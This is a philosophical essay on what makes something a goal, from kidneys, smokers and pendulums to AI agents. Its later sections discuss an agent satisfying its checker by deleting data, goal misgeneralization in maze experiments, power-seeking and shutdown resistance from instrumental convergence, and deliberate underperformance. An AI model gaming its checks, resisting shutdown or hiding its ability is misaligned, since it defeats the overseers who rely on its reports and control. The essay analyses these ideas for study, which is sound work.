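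As Tugby explains it, Nagel's definition applies to a system with several parts and a state G that the system can be in. Nagel calls a change in one part a primary variation if it would take the system out of G when every other part stayed the same. The system is directed towards G if its other parts change in response, so that it stays in G or moves back towards it. For example, if you drink a litre of water, your blood will become too dilute unless something else changes. Your kidneys then remove more water and your muscles release less, until the blood is about 90 per cent water again. A system that can cope with a wider range of primary variations is more strongly directed towards G.

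Let G be having nicotine in the blood. A closed shop would leave a smoker without nicotine if she did nothing else, but she walks to another shop. If that is closed too, she asks a friend for a cigarette. She meets the definition just as the kidneys do, and we can apply it without asking what smoking does to her health. The salmon at the waterfall and the hunger striker meet it too, so bad goals are no longer a special problem.

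The definition isn't perfect even for smokers. Okasha points out that people are often erratic, and may pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, or give up when their first attempt fails. A man who finds the shop shut and goes straight home still wanted a cigarette when he set out.

### Bedau's pendulums

A bigger problem is that a marble in a bowl and the weight on a pendulum also meet the definition. Bedau calls the task of finding a condition that excludes such systems the "equilibrium problem".

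Marbles and thermostats can behave in exactly the same way. Suppose a heater warms a room at a rate proportional to how far the room is below its set temperature, and a marble in a bowl of syrup moves towards the bottom at a rate proportional to its distance from it. If x is the distance from the final state, both obey the equation

dx/dt = −kx

With k at 0.5 per minute, a room that is 4 degrees too cold will be about 1.5 degrees too cold after two minutes, and a marble 4 centimetres from the bottom will be about 1.5 centimetres from it. Nahas cites the philosopher William Wimsatt for the general point that you can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system has negative feedback or is settling into equilibrium.

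One possible definition is that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau rejects this because there are surely living things that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals all the same. A marble also doesn't acquire a goal just because someone hopes it will reach the bottom.

Nagel thought marbles and pendulums were too simple to be goal-directed. He added the condition that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. It isn't clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tries several versions of the condition on increasingly complicated pendulums, none of which is trying to do anything. The "rubber pendulum" hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. The "balloon pendulum" hangs from a balloon, and gravity pulls on the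 pendulum slightly less as the balloon rises. The "magnetic pendulum" has a steel bob that swings above a magnet.

| Added condition | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits the rubber and balloon pendulums |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | It admits the magnetic pendulum, which both gravity and the magnet pull back |
| The restoring forces are coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond to the blood and not to each other |
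| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing forces | It excludes most systems that really have goals, because they match each disturbance with a response |
| They are independent, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | It admits the marble in the bowl |
| The causal link between them is not simple and direct | It admits any pendulum that is complicated enough |

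Nagel defended the fifth condition with the example of a Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that controls how much steam enters an engine. When the governor is connected, the spread of its arms depends on the engine's speed. If someone disconnects it, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The balance therefore depends on how the engine is put together, not on the laws of nature alone. But Bedau points out that the same is true of the marble, which no longer rolls back when pushed if someone smashes the bowl.

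Bedau gives a counterexample to the last condition: a pendulum whose steel bob hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The length of the rubber band depends on the temperature, which depends on how many vehicles are crossing the Golden Gate Bridge. The link between the forces is very indirect, but the pendulum still isn't trying to come to rest.

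Tugby is less troubled by these examples, since they rely on intuitions about what we would call a goal. Perhaps a marble in a bowl does have a goal, but to a much lower degree than a missile, because it won't return if someone takes it out of the bowl. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have been willing to say something similar about a magnetic compass. This would let us say that the smoker has a goal without having to deny that the marble has one. But a marble in a bowl a mile wide recovers from far more disturbances than one in a cereal bowl, and it doesn't seem any closer to trying to reach the bottom. Nagel himself admitted that if every system that returns to equilibrium had a goal, the word would apply too widely to distinguish anything, since nearly every process would have one.

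We could instead require a goal-directed system to have negative feedback inside it. Tugby thinks this excludes marbles and pendulums, and it should still include smokers, because their craving depends on how much nicotine they have had. This is probably the best version of the cybernetic theory. But the slope under a marble also changes with the marble's position and pushes it back, so we need to explain why that isn't feedback. We can't just answer that a thermostat has a detector and a marble doesn't, because a detector is a part whose function is to detect something, and what gives a part its function is one of the questions we began with.

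### Requiring a benefit

Bedau thinks the marble lacks a goal because nothing benefits when it returns to the bottom, not because of how it works. A woodpecker, by contrast, benefits from finding grubs, and the people who run a steam engine benefit from its governor.

To test this idea, Bedau imagines an animal whose balance organ is a small bowl holding something like a marble. The animal keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. Bedau also imagines people who put a marble in a bowl on a surface to measure how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble rolls just as it did before, but its rolling now contributes to a goal. Bedau argues that being part of a larger and more complicated system doesn't explain the difference, because a solar system with many planets, moons and comets could contain a part that settles into equilibrium, and neither that part nor the solar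 system would have a goal.

In Bedau's sense, something is good for a plant if it promotes the plant's own interests, whatever anyone else thinks of the plant. Water can be good for a plant without the plant caring about it. A plant's interests can include flourishing as well as surviving, so Bedau's condition is broader than a survival test.

Requiring a benefit still brings back the problem of bad goals. Salmon spawning meets Bedau's condition, because he asks only that the behaviour benefit someone or something, and spawning benefits the young. If the benefit has to outweigh the harm, smoking most cigarettes doesn't meet the condition, and the results are much the same as when goals were defined by survival. If any benefit is enough, smoking meets the condition because it brings pleasure or relief, but then it is hard to find anything that doesn't. Smoking also benefits the tobacconist,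 and a mouse infected with *Toxoplasma* benefits the parasite when it walks up to a cat. Even an ordinary marble meets the condition if a child enjoys watching it.

Bedau treats benefit as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal, which doesn't imply that the mouse is trying to be eaten. Bedau also allows that a goal-directed system might not actually be of value, as long as an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. This helps with the hunger striker, who believes that the concession is worth the risk. It doesn't help with a smoker who has come to think that cigarettes do her no good and goes out for them anyway, or with a monkey that presses for codeine and presumably has no beliefs about value. If we reply that wanting something is a way of valuing it, the condition means only that goals belong to creatures with desires, and we would need a theory of desire like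 the one Okasha's animal researchers are looking for.

### Pursuing a way of life

Nahas uses the phrase "bad goals" for smoking, self-harm and the salmon's swim, and doesn't think these cases refute the organizational account, but prefers a different theory, on which organisms are agents that pursue a way of life. An agent has a repertoire, the range of things it can do, and its surroundings offer affordances, or opportunities to do them. Explaining an action by its goal means showing that the goal required that action in that situation.

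Nahas compares a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl with a mouse that goes there for a piece of cheese. The ball can only take the path of least resistance. The mouse might have ignored the cheese, and if something frightens it halfway there, it may jump out of the bowl. For Nahas, this open-endedness is why it makes sense to say that the mouse should have done something else. A thermostat also lacks this open-endedness, because its goal, if it has one, never changes.

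Nahas borrows the biologist E. S. Russell's distinction between an animal's goals and its end. Goals are what particular activities aim at, such as escaping a dog or burying an acorn. A squirrel's end is to live as a squirrel, and this explains why its many activities fit together. But an end doesn't help explain a single action. A squid squirts ink to get away from a predator. Saying that it did so in order to be a squid would be uninformative, because being a squid also involves many times when it doesn't squirt ink.

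A way of life doesn't have to keep the animal alive. Dying after spawning is part of living as a salmon, so the swim to spawn fits the salmon's goal even though it kills the fish. A way of life is also flexible. Nahas describes a goat that was born without working front legs and learned to walk on its hind legs. Its spine, pelvis and muscles developed differently to suit this way of walking, and Nahas says it had found another way to live a goat's life.

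It is much harder to say what belongs to a human way of life. If it includes whatever a person regularly does, it includes smoking and every other habit. If it includes only what is typical of human beings, it leaves out hunger strikes. Nahas avoids this difficulty by defining goals independently of ends, so a smoker can have the goal of getting a cigarette whether or not smoking belongs to a human way of life.

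But then ways of life don't explain what makes nicotine the smoker's goal. The definition in terms of repertoire and affordances has to explain that, and it already relies on the idea of a goal. Nahas acknowledges that the theory assumes goals, whereas the organizational account tries to derive them from something more basic, and recalls Bertrand Russell's joke about the benefits of theft over honest toil. Nahas replies that scientists often use concepts they haven't derived from anything more basic. For instance, they can explain how a fluid flows by its viscosity without deriving viscosity from the behaviour of molecules. This defence is reasonable if we only want to use the word "goal" in science, but it doesn't help us decide a disputed case, such as the monkey that bites itself.

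### Goals as powers

Tugby also thinks we can't define goals without referring to survival, but for a different reason. If goals are patterns of successful behaviour, it is unclear what an animal was trying to do when it failed. Tugby's example is a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it. He might have wanted milk, a cuddle or someone to play with, and nothing that happened shows which he wanted.

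Asking what would have stopped the crying may not tell us what the crying was for, because what an animal would do isn't always a guide to what it was trying to do. Tugby takes up the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. The dog seems to want to get out, but it might not leave if someone opened the door. If the air outside were freezing, it might put its nose out and decide to stay. To define its goal by what it would do, we would have to say that it would leave unless its goal changed, and that uses the word we were trying to define. Tests of this kind are still good evidence. We can learn a lot about a smoker's goal by closing the nearest shop and seeing what she does, even if what she would do isn't what makes it her goal.

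Tugby proposes that goals come from powers, which are real properties of things, not just summaries of how they behave. Salt has the power to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet, and this power is directed towards dissolving. Tugby draws on the philosopher Nicholas Kroll, who holds that when something activates a power, either the result follows at once or a process begins that would lead to it if nothing interfered. On this view all powers are directed, even those of an electron, but Tugby reserves the word "goal" for complex systems whose powers show plasticity and perseverance. A missile that misses its target still had the goal of hitting it, because its power was directed towards doing so.

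This theory handles failure well, and it allows for harmful ends, since a power can be directed towards anything. Tugby deliberately leaves aside whether goals have to be good for something. Critics of Kroll complain that being "directed" towards an end is no easier to understand than having a power, and the same complaint applies here. According to the theory, there is a fact about why a monkey's biting is directed towards calm and not just towards biting, but the theory gives us no new way to find out what that fact is.

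The theory may also rely on survival to identify goals. Tugby says that a system's goals depend on its characteristic powers. A smoker's body has the power to develop cancer, and a tumour can be remarkably good at growing back after treatment, but growing tumours presumably isn't a goal because it isn't characteristic of human bodies. Smoking isn't characteristic of them either, so the same reason would rule it out as a goal. Elsewhere, Tugby denies that genes that cause cancer have the function of damaging the body, on the grounds that such damage goes against the biological goal of survival. If we used that reason to decide which of a smoker's powers give her a goal, we would exclude both smoking and growing tumours.

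### Excluding the marble but not the smoker

These theories leave us with a dilemma. If we define goals by plasticity and perseverance, marbles have goals as well as smokers. Requiring the behaviour to do some good rules out marbles, but it tends to rule out smokers too. These exclusions are linked. The marble seems to have no goal partly because nothing is at stake for it. The obvious way to put something at stake is to require that the behaviour serve the system's survival, its interests or its characteristic way of living, and bad goals often work against all of these.

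We might avoid the dilemma by asking only once, about the whole system, whether anything is at stake for it. Nahas separates the conditions something must meet before we can explain it by its goals from the content of those explanations. A person, unlike a marble, can be better or worse off, and so can have goals. We could then use plasticity and perseverance to find out what a person's goals are, without asking whether each goal is good for the person.

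This doesn't work, because living things can do something persistently without trying to do it. Suppose a man is asleep on a mattress that sags in the middle, and he rolls back to the middle from either side however often his wife pushes him away. He can be better or worse off, and his rolling is as persistent as the marble's, but he isn't trying to reach the middle of the bed. Requiring each behaviour to have a benefit makes the problem worse. Rolling to the middle may benefit him by keeping him from falling out, so he could pass a test that the smoker fails.

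A stricter test of plasticity, which requires taking detours, does better. A smoker who finds a wall between her and the shop will walk away from the shop for a while to get round it. If the sleeper's wife puts a bolster down the bed, he comes to rest against it, as a marble would against a pebble. The test would therefore include the smoker and exclude the sleeper and the marble. But it would also exclude the kidneys, which never take a detour, and probably the tadpole that is turning into a frog. Requiring beliefs and desires has the same drawback. That may be acceptable, but Nagel looked at behaviour in order to include cases like these, and they were also much of the reason for defining goals by survival.

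## What an artificial agent is trying to do

A test for goals that requires detours excludes kidneys but includes some computer programs, which aren't alive. Suppose an office asks a software agent to merge the duplicate entries in its customer database. The agent is a language model, a program that generates text, and it repeatedly writes a command and reads the result before writing the next. If someone else is using part of the database, the agent works on a different part and comes back later. When no duplicates remain, the process ends and the computer clears it from memory.

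An agent that merges the duplicates finishes and stops running after ten minutes, while one that idles runs until the office's one-hour time limit. Its chance of still running after twenty minutes is therefore 0 if it does the job and 1 if it idles. This makes merging the duplicates a bad goal for the process in the same sense that spawning is a bad goal for a salmon.

Under a survival-based rule, the agent would have no goal in merging duplicates, and the rule might also assign the wrong goal to another of its actions. Suppose the office's system shuts down any process that loses its database connection for more than a minute. When the connection drops, the agent restores it, which keeps the process running. Under the rule, the goal of reconnecting would be to avoid the shutdown. But the agent reconnects to merge the remaining duplicates, and it lets the connection close once it has merged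 them. Under the organizational account, the agent has no goals at all, because the process doesn't make or maintain the parts it runs on.

A defender could say that the model persists rather than the process, as others said of the salmon's lineage. The company that sells the model keeps a copy of it, and continues to offer it partly because it finishes jobs. But on this view every job has the same goal, staying in service, and that goal can't explain why the agent has just opened the customer table. The agent would also still merge the duplicates this afternoon if the company had already decided to withdraw the model tonight.

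The selected-effects account defines a behaviour's function by the effects for which it was selected in the past. For this agent, that selection happened in training. If the developers rewarded the model whenever a checking program found no duplicates, the function of the agent's behaviour is to make the checker find none. Merging duplicates usually achieves this, but deleting the whole database would too.

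The agent's behaviour suggests that its goal is to complete the task. If the office adds twenty more duplicates, the agent works for longer, and if a colleague merges them first, it stops. It also isn't trying to end its own process, because it could do that at any moment with a single command and doesn't until the work is finished.

### How training resembles natural selection

Training most closely resembles natural selection in reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and changes so as to earn more. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) explains the similarity. Natural selection makes a trait more common in a population if the animals that have it leave more offspring. Training changes a system's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and tends to preserve combinations whose outputs bring reward. It can therefore give functions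 to the features it preserves, as learning does in Dretske's theory.

Butlin thinks that having a goal takes more than this. AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, learned to label pictures from examples with the right labels attached. It has a function but no goal, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an output changes the situation that the system faces next, and the system can learn to do something now for the sake of a later reward. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

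R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the database agent has to make a backup before it can merge anything. The backup earns 0, merging earns 1 and ends the job, and γ is 0.9. Once the estimate for merging has reached 1, the adjustment for the backup is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − Q(backup), which is zero only when Q(backup) is 0.9. The backup now has value because it leads to merging, though it earns no reward itself. Butlin holds that a system has goals when it has learned to produce outputs for this kind of reason, and that it keeps them after developers stop adjusting its weights.

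Developers could also train a second system to copy everything the first one does. Butlin would deny that the copy has goals, because it learned only to match the first system's outputs, not to exploit their consequences. This verdict has the same drawback as Millikan's on a double with no history, because we could predict the copy's next command as well as the first system's by assuming that it was looking for duplicates.

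### The agent that went to the corner

A trained system may pursue something that never earned a reward in itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a simulated mouse earned its reward by reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and standard training could produce agents that went to the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

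The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an older example, in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts another older experiment, in which agents needed keys to open chests, and chests were twice as common as keys during training. When keys were more common, the agents collected all of them, although they could use only half.

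Simple arithmetic shows how the mouse's mistake can survive training. Suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0.99 on average, and a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1. If training stops once a mouse is within 0.01 of the best possible score, it can stop with either one. If both mice are then put in mazes where the cheese is in the corner only 10 per cent of the time, the first mouse's average score falls to 0.10, while the second still scores 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which shows that training can end with the wrong mouse but not how often it will.

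The mouse's tendency to go to the corner lasted only because it led to cheese, so on the selected-effects account, going there has the function of getting cheese. By that standard, a mouse that runs past the cheese has failed, and its designers would agree. But this function doesn't predict where the mouse will go. For that we need to know that it heads for the corner, which has become a proxy for the cheese. Butlin's theory ties goals to reward, so it also seems to imply that the mouse's goal is the cheese, though he says he isn't trying to define what separates goal-directed behaviour from habit.

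A program generated the mazes, so the route to the corner differed from maze to maze and the mouse had to find it. The mouse therefore probably wasn't acting out of habit, at least if habit means repeating the same movements. A survival-based account of goals leaves out this behavior, since neither the corner nor the cheese helps keep the simulated mouse in existence.

### Where the likeness fails

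Unlike natural selection, a designer can look for situations in which an agent's proxy will mislead it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training methods based on regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score in the same maze. Part of the program chooses mazes where the gap is large for the mouse to train on. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the gap is large in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the program tends to choose those. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the error for any mixture of the available mazes. The versions they tested did better than standard training but still sometimes produced mice that pursued the wrong goal.

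A bigger difference is that failing badly enough kills an animal, whereas a system that earns no reward usually just gets new weights and another attempt. Training therefore favours whatever the developers reward, which for the database agent includes finishing and stopping, and it needn't favour systems that keep themselves running.

What does survive or disappear in training is smaller than the whole system. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* analyses an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations inside it that influence what it does. We should expect to find patterns that lead to behaviour that gets those same patterns selected. This sounds like a survival-based account with the pattern in place of the organism. But very different motivations can pass the same selection. With some invented details, three of them might affect the database agent as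 follows:

| What the agent wants | Why it does well in training | What it might do at the office |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The checker gives reward | Delete entries if that satisfies the checker |
| Some long-term outcome, such as more paperclips | Doing well gets it put to use | Merge duplicates while looking for ways to gain power |
| Many specific things that training rewarded | Each one earned reward in some kind of job | Probably much what it did in training, unless the job is unusual |

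All three motivations would be good at getting themselves selected, but only an AI that wanted to be selected for its own sake would have persistence as its final goal. The paperclip-seeker wants to be selected as a means to paperclips. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that AIs that behave identically in training can produce radically different results in deployment. So surviving selection explains why a pattern exists, but we need other evidence to find out what it aims at.

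Selection doesn't explain everything about what an AI ends up wanting either. Training can't reward behaviour the system never tries, and language models start with tendencies they picked up from human text. Developers also test a model before releasing it and may retrain it if they dislike the results, which is closer to breeding than to natural selection. The follow-up adds that the selection model leaves out an AI's own reflection on its aims, which might matter most.

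A reward can also affect behaviour where nobody meant it to apply. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company unknowingly gave high rewards for metaphors about creatures when it trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and the metaphors then spread. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, so a third of the mentions appeared in other responses. The rewards explain why ChatGPT mentioned goblins, but they don't show that it was trying to. We would have better reason to think so if it had steered conversations towards subjects where a goblin would fit.

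### Staying on in order to finish

An agent might resist being switched off even if survival has nothing to do with what makes something its goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) sets out the usual argument, from Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, that some things are useful for almost any goal, most obviously staying in existence. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. So a capable agent will tend to protect itself whatever its goal is, unless it has a reason not to.

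Survival is only a means in this argument. In the example of the animal in winter, D measured how much a behaviour adds to the chance of survival. The instrumental argument needs a measure of how much survival adds to the chance of reaching the goal:

I = P(task done | keeps running) − P(task done | stops now)

Suppose the database agent is halfway through its task and has a 0.95 chance of finishing if it keeps running. If it stops, there is a 0.60 chance that a colleague will finish the job. Then I, the difference between these probabilities, is 0.35, and the agent has a reason to keep running. Once it has merged the last duplicate, both probabilities are 1, so I is 0 and the agent no longer has that reason. We can calculate I only if we already know what the task is, so the value of I can't be what makes the task the agent's goal.

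A positive I doesn't always justify resisting, either. If the agent blocked an attempt to switch it off, the office might distrust its work and restore the old database. If there were a 0.5 chance of this, the chance that the job gets done would fall to 0.475, compared with 0.60 if the agent stopped.

Fourie (2025) draws the same distinction in older terms. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from the people who design, train and use them. What an end requires becomes necessary only once someone has imposed that end. For example, a bed has to bear a person's weight only because it is for sleeping on.

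Recent critics accept that some means are useful for many goals but doubt how much follows. Dmitri Gallow, as Tarsney reports, doesn't think seeking power is one of those means. David Thorstad examined several mathematical theorems about power-seeking and argues that they don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney replies that the original idea contains some truth. He tries to state it without assuming anything about what the agent wants, by treating its goals as if they were drawn at random.

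Suppose that switching an agent off leads to outcome A, while leaving it on lets it choose between B and C. If we know nothing about its goals, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a two-thirds chance that it would rather stay on. If staying on let it choose between nine outcomes instead of two, the chance would be nine in ten.

But Tarsney concedes that this may not help us predict much, since we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. The argument is more useful for agents with a chance of nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. It is less useful for the database agent, whose goals are far from random. Its developers trained it to finish the job and stop, so the outcome they rewarded includes being off afterward.

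### Is survival the only real goal?

The writer Jamie Freestone thinks the instrumental argument reverses the order of goals. In Freestone's view, self-perpetuation is the final goal, if anything is, and goals such as managing a schedule or making paperclips can only derive from it. A thing can perpetuate itself without doing anything else, but it can't do anything else for long unless it perpetuates itself. Whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, so Freestone concludes that a competent AI would have to put its own survival first.

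Freestone admits that part of this is a tautology. The rest confuses what an agent needs in order to act with what it is trying to do. The database agent has to exist for ten minutes to do its job, but the office's computer keeps it running, and it disappears when the job is done. Freestone also mentions parasites so virulent that they die out with their hosts, and allows that an AI might destroy humanity and then stop because nobody was left to run the power stations. These examples suggest that survival determines which things are still around later, but they don't show that everything that exists now is trying to survive.

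Heylighen (2026) agrees in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an agent's own goals come from self-maintenance, but reaches almost the opposite conclusion about AI. Organisms must keep rebuilding themselves, and evolution has given them internal stand-ins for natural selection, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Current AI systems don't rebuild themselves, and people select them for being useful. Heylighen therefore calls them "allotelic", meaning their goals come from others, and sees no reason they would want to survive or dominate anyone.

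This fits the database agent well, since the office chose its task. But a goal that comes from someone else can still be the agent's own, as when a manager gives an employee a job. And the simulated mouse's goal came from neither survival nor its users. Nobody asked it to go to the corner, and its designers would have preferred it not to.

Heylighen also rejects the instrumental argument, because he thinks it assumes an agent whose every step serves one fixed goal. Such an agent would have far too many possibilities to compare. A chess game with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. Language models avoid this problem by choosing steps that seem plausible given human writing, which also brings in human values. He thinks turning people into paperclips would never come up as a possible step.

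This may be a good reason to doubt that an AI could plan for every possible obstacle. It is a weaker reason to think that an AI won't protect itself, because an AI doesn't need an exhaustive search to notice that a shutdown would interrupt its job. Human writing is also full of people and machines trying to stay alive, so self-protection could easily look like a plausible next step. Whether an agent takes that step is a question about its behaviour, which its lack of a metabolism doesn't answer.

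### Can anyone measure a goal?

Matt MacDermott and colleagues have proposed measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal by how well we can predict its behaviour if we assume it is doing its best to reach that goal. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest for pursuing cheese, and one that always takes the single best route to it scores highest.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so the score can't separate a mouse looking for cheese from one that isn't. Adding a second mouse can make the calculation unmanageable, because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other does. There is also always a more specific goal that fits the same behaviour. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and might want to eat it now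 or just to have it.

Looking inside the system may not reveal its goal, because different internal states can serve the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. They also point out that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. A mouse searching for cheese, for example, might be aware only of looking for something yellow. They conclude that a measurement reflects how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

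A defender can accept much of this. How well a hypothesis predicts an agent's behaviour is a matter of fact even though someone chose the hypothesis, just as a car's speed is a matter of fact once we say what it is moving relative to. The experiment with the weights also has a limited reach, because a goal that is hard to read from a network's weights might be easier to detect from its activity while it works. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and don't apply the measures too widely.

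*Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* traces a further problem to Rohin Shah. Any behaviour is the best way of reaching some goal if the goal can be to do exactly that. The usual answer is to ask whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a simple mechanism would. Laurent Orseau and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation for movements in simple simulated worlds, favouring simpler explanations. They classed running in circles as mechanical and going straight to a particular place as the work of an agent. This approach could also help with the marble, since the slope of the bowl explains its path without any goal. But what counts as simple depends partly on the language we use to describe things, so the test still involves some choice.

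Measurement also has to separate a lack of interest from a lack of ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first tests what an agent can do, then compares the result with what it does. If the database agent can merge 90 per cent of duplicates in a test but merges only 45 per cent at the office, it is using half its ability, so something other than inability must explain the difference.

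Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch agents in realistic simulations than try to identify their goals. But we still have to decide what to change in a simulation, and comparing rival goals helps us decide. The office might want to know whether its agent is trying to remove duplicates or only to satisfy the checker. It could plant a pair of duplicates that the checker can't detect and let the agent read the checker's code. An agent that cared only about the checker would have no reason to merge that pair. If the agent did merge it, the office still wouldn't know whether the agent wanted the duplicates gone for good or only for that day, but it could test this by putting some back the next day.
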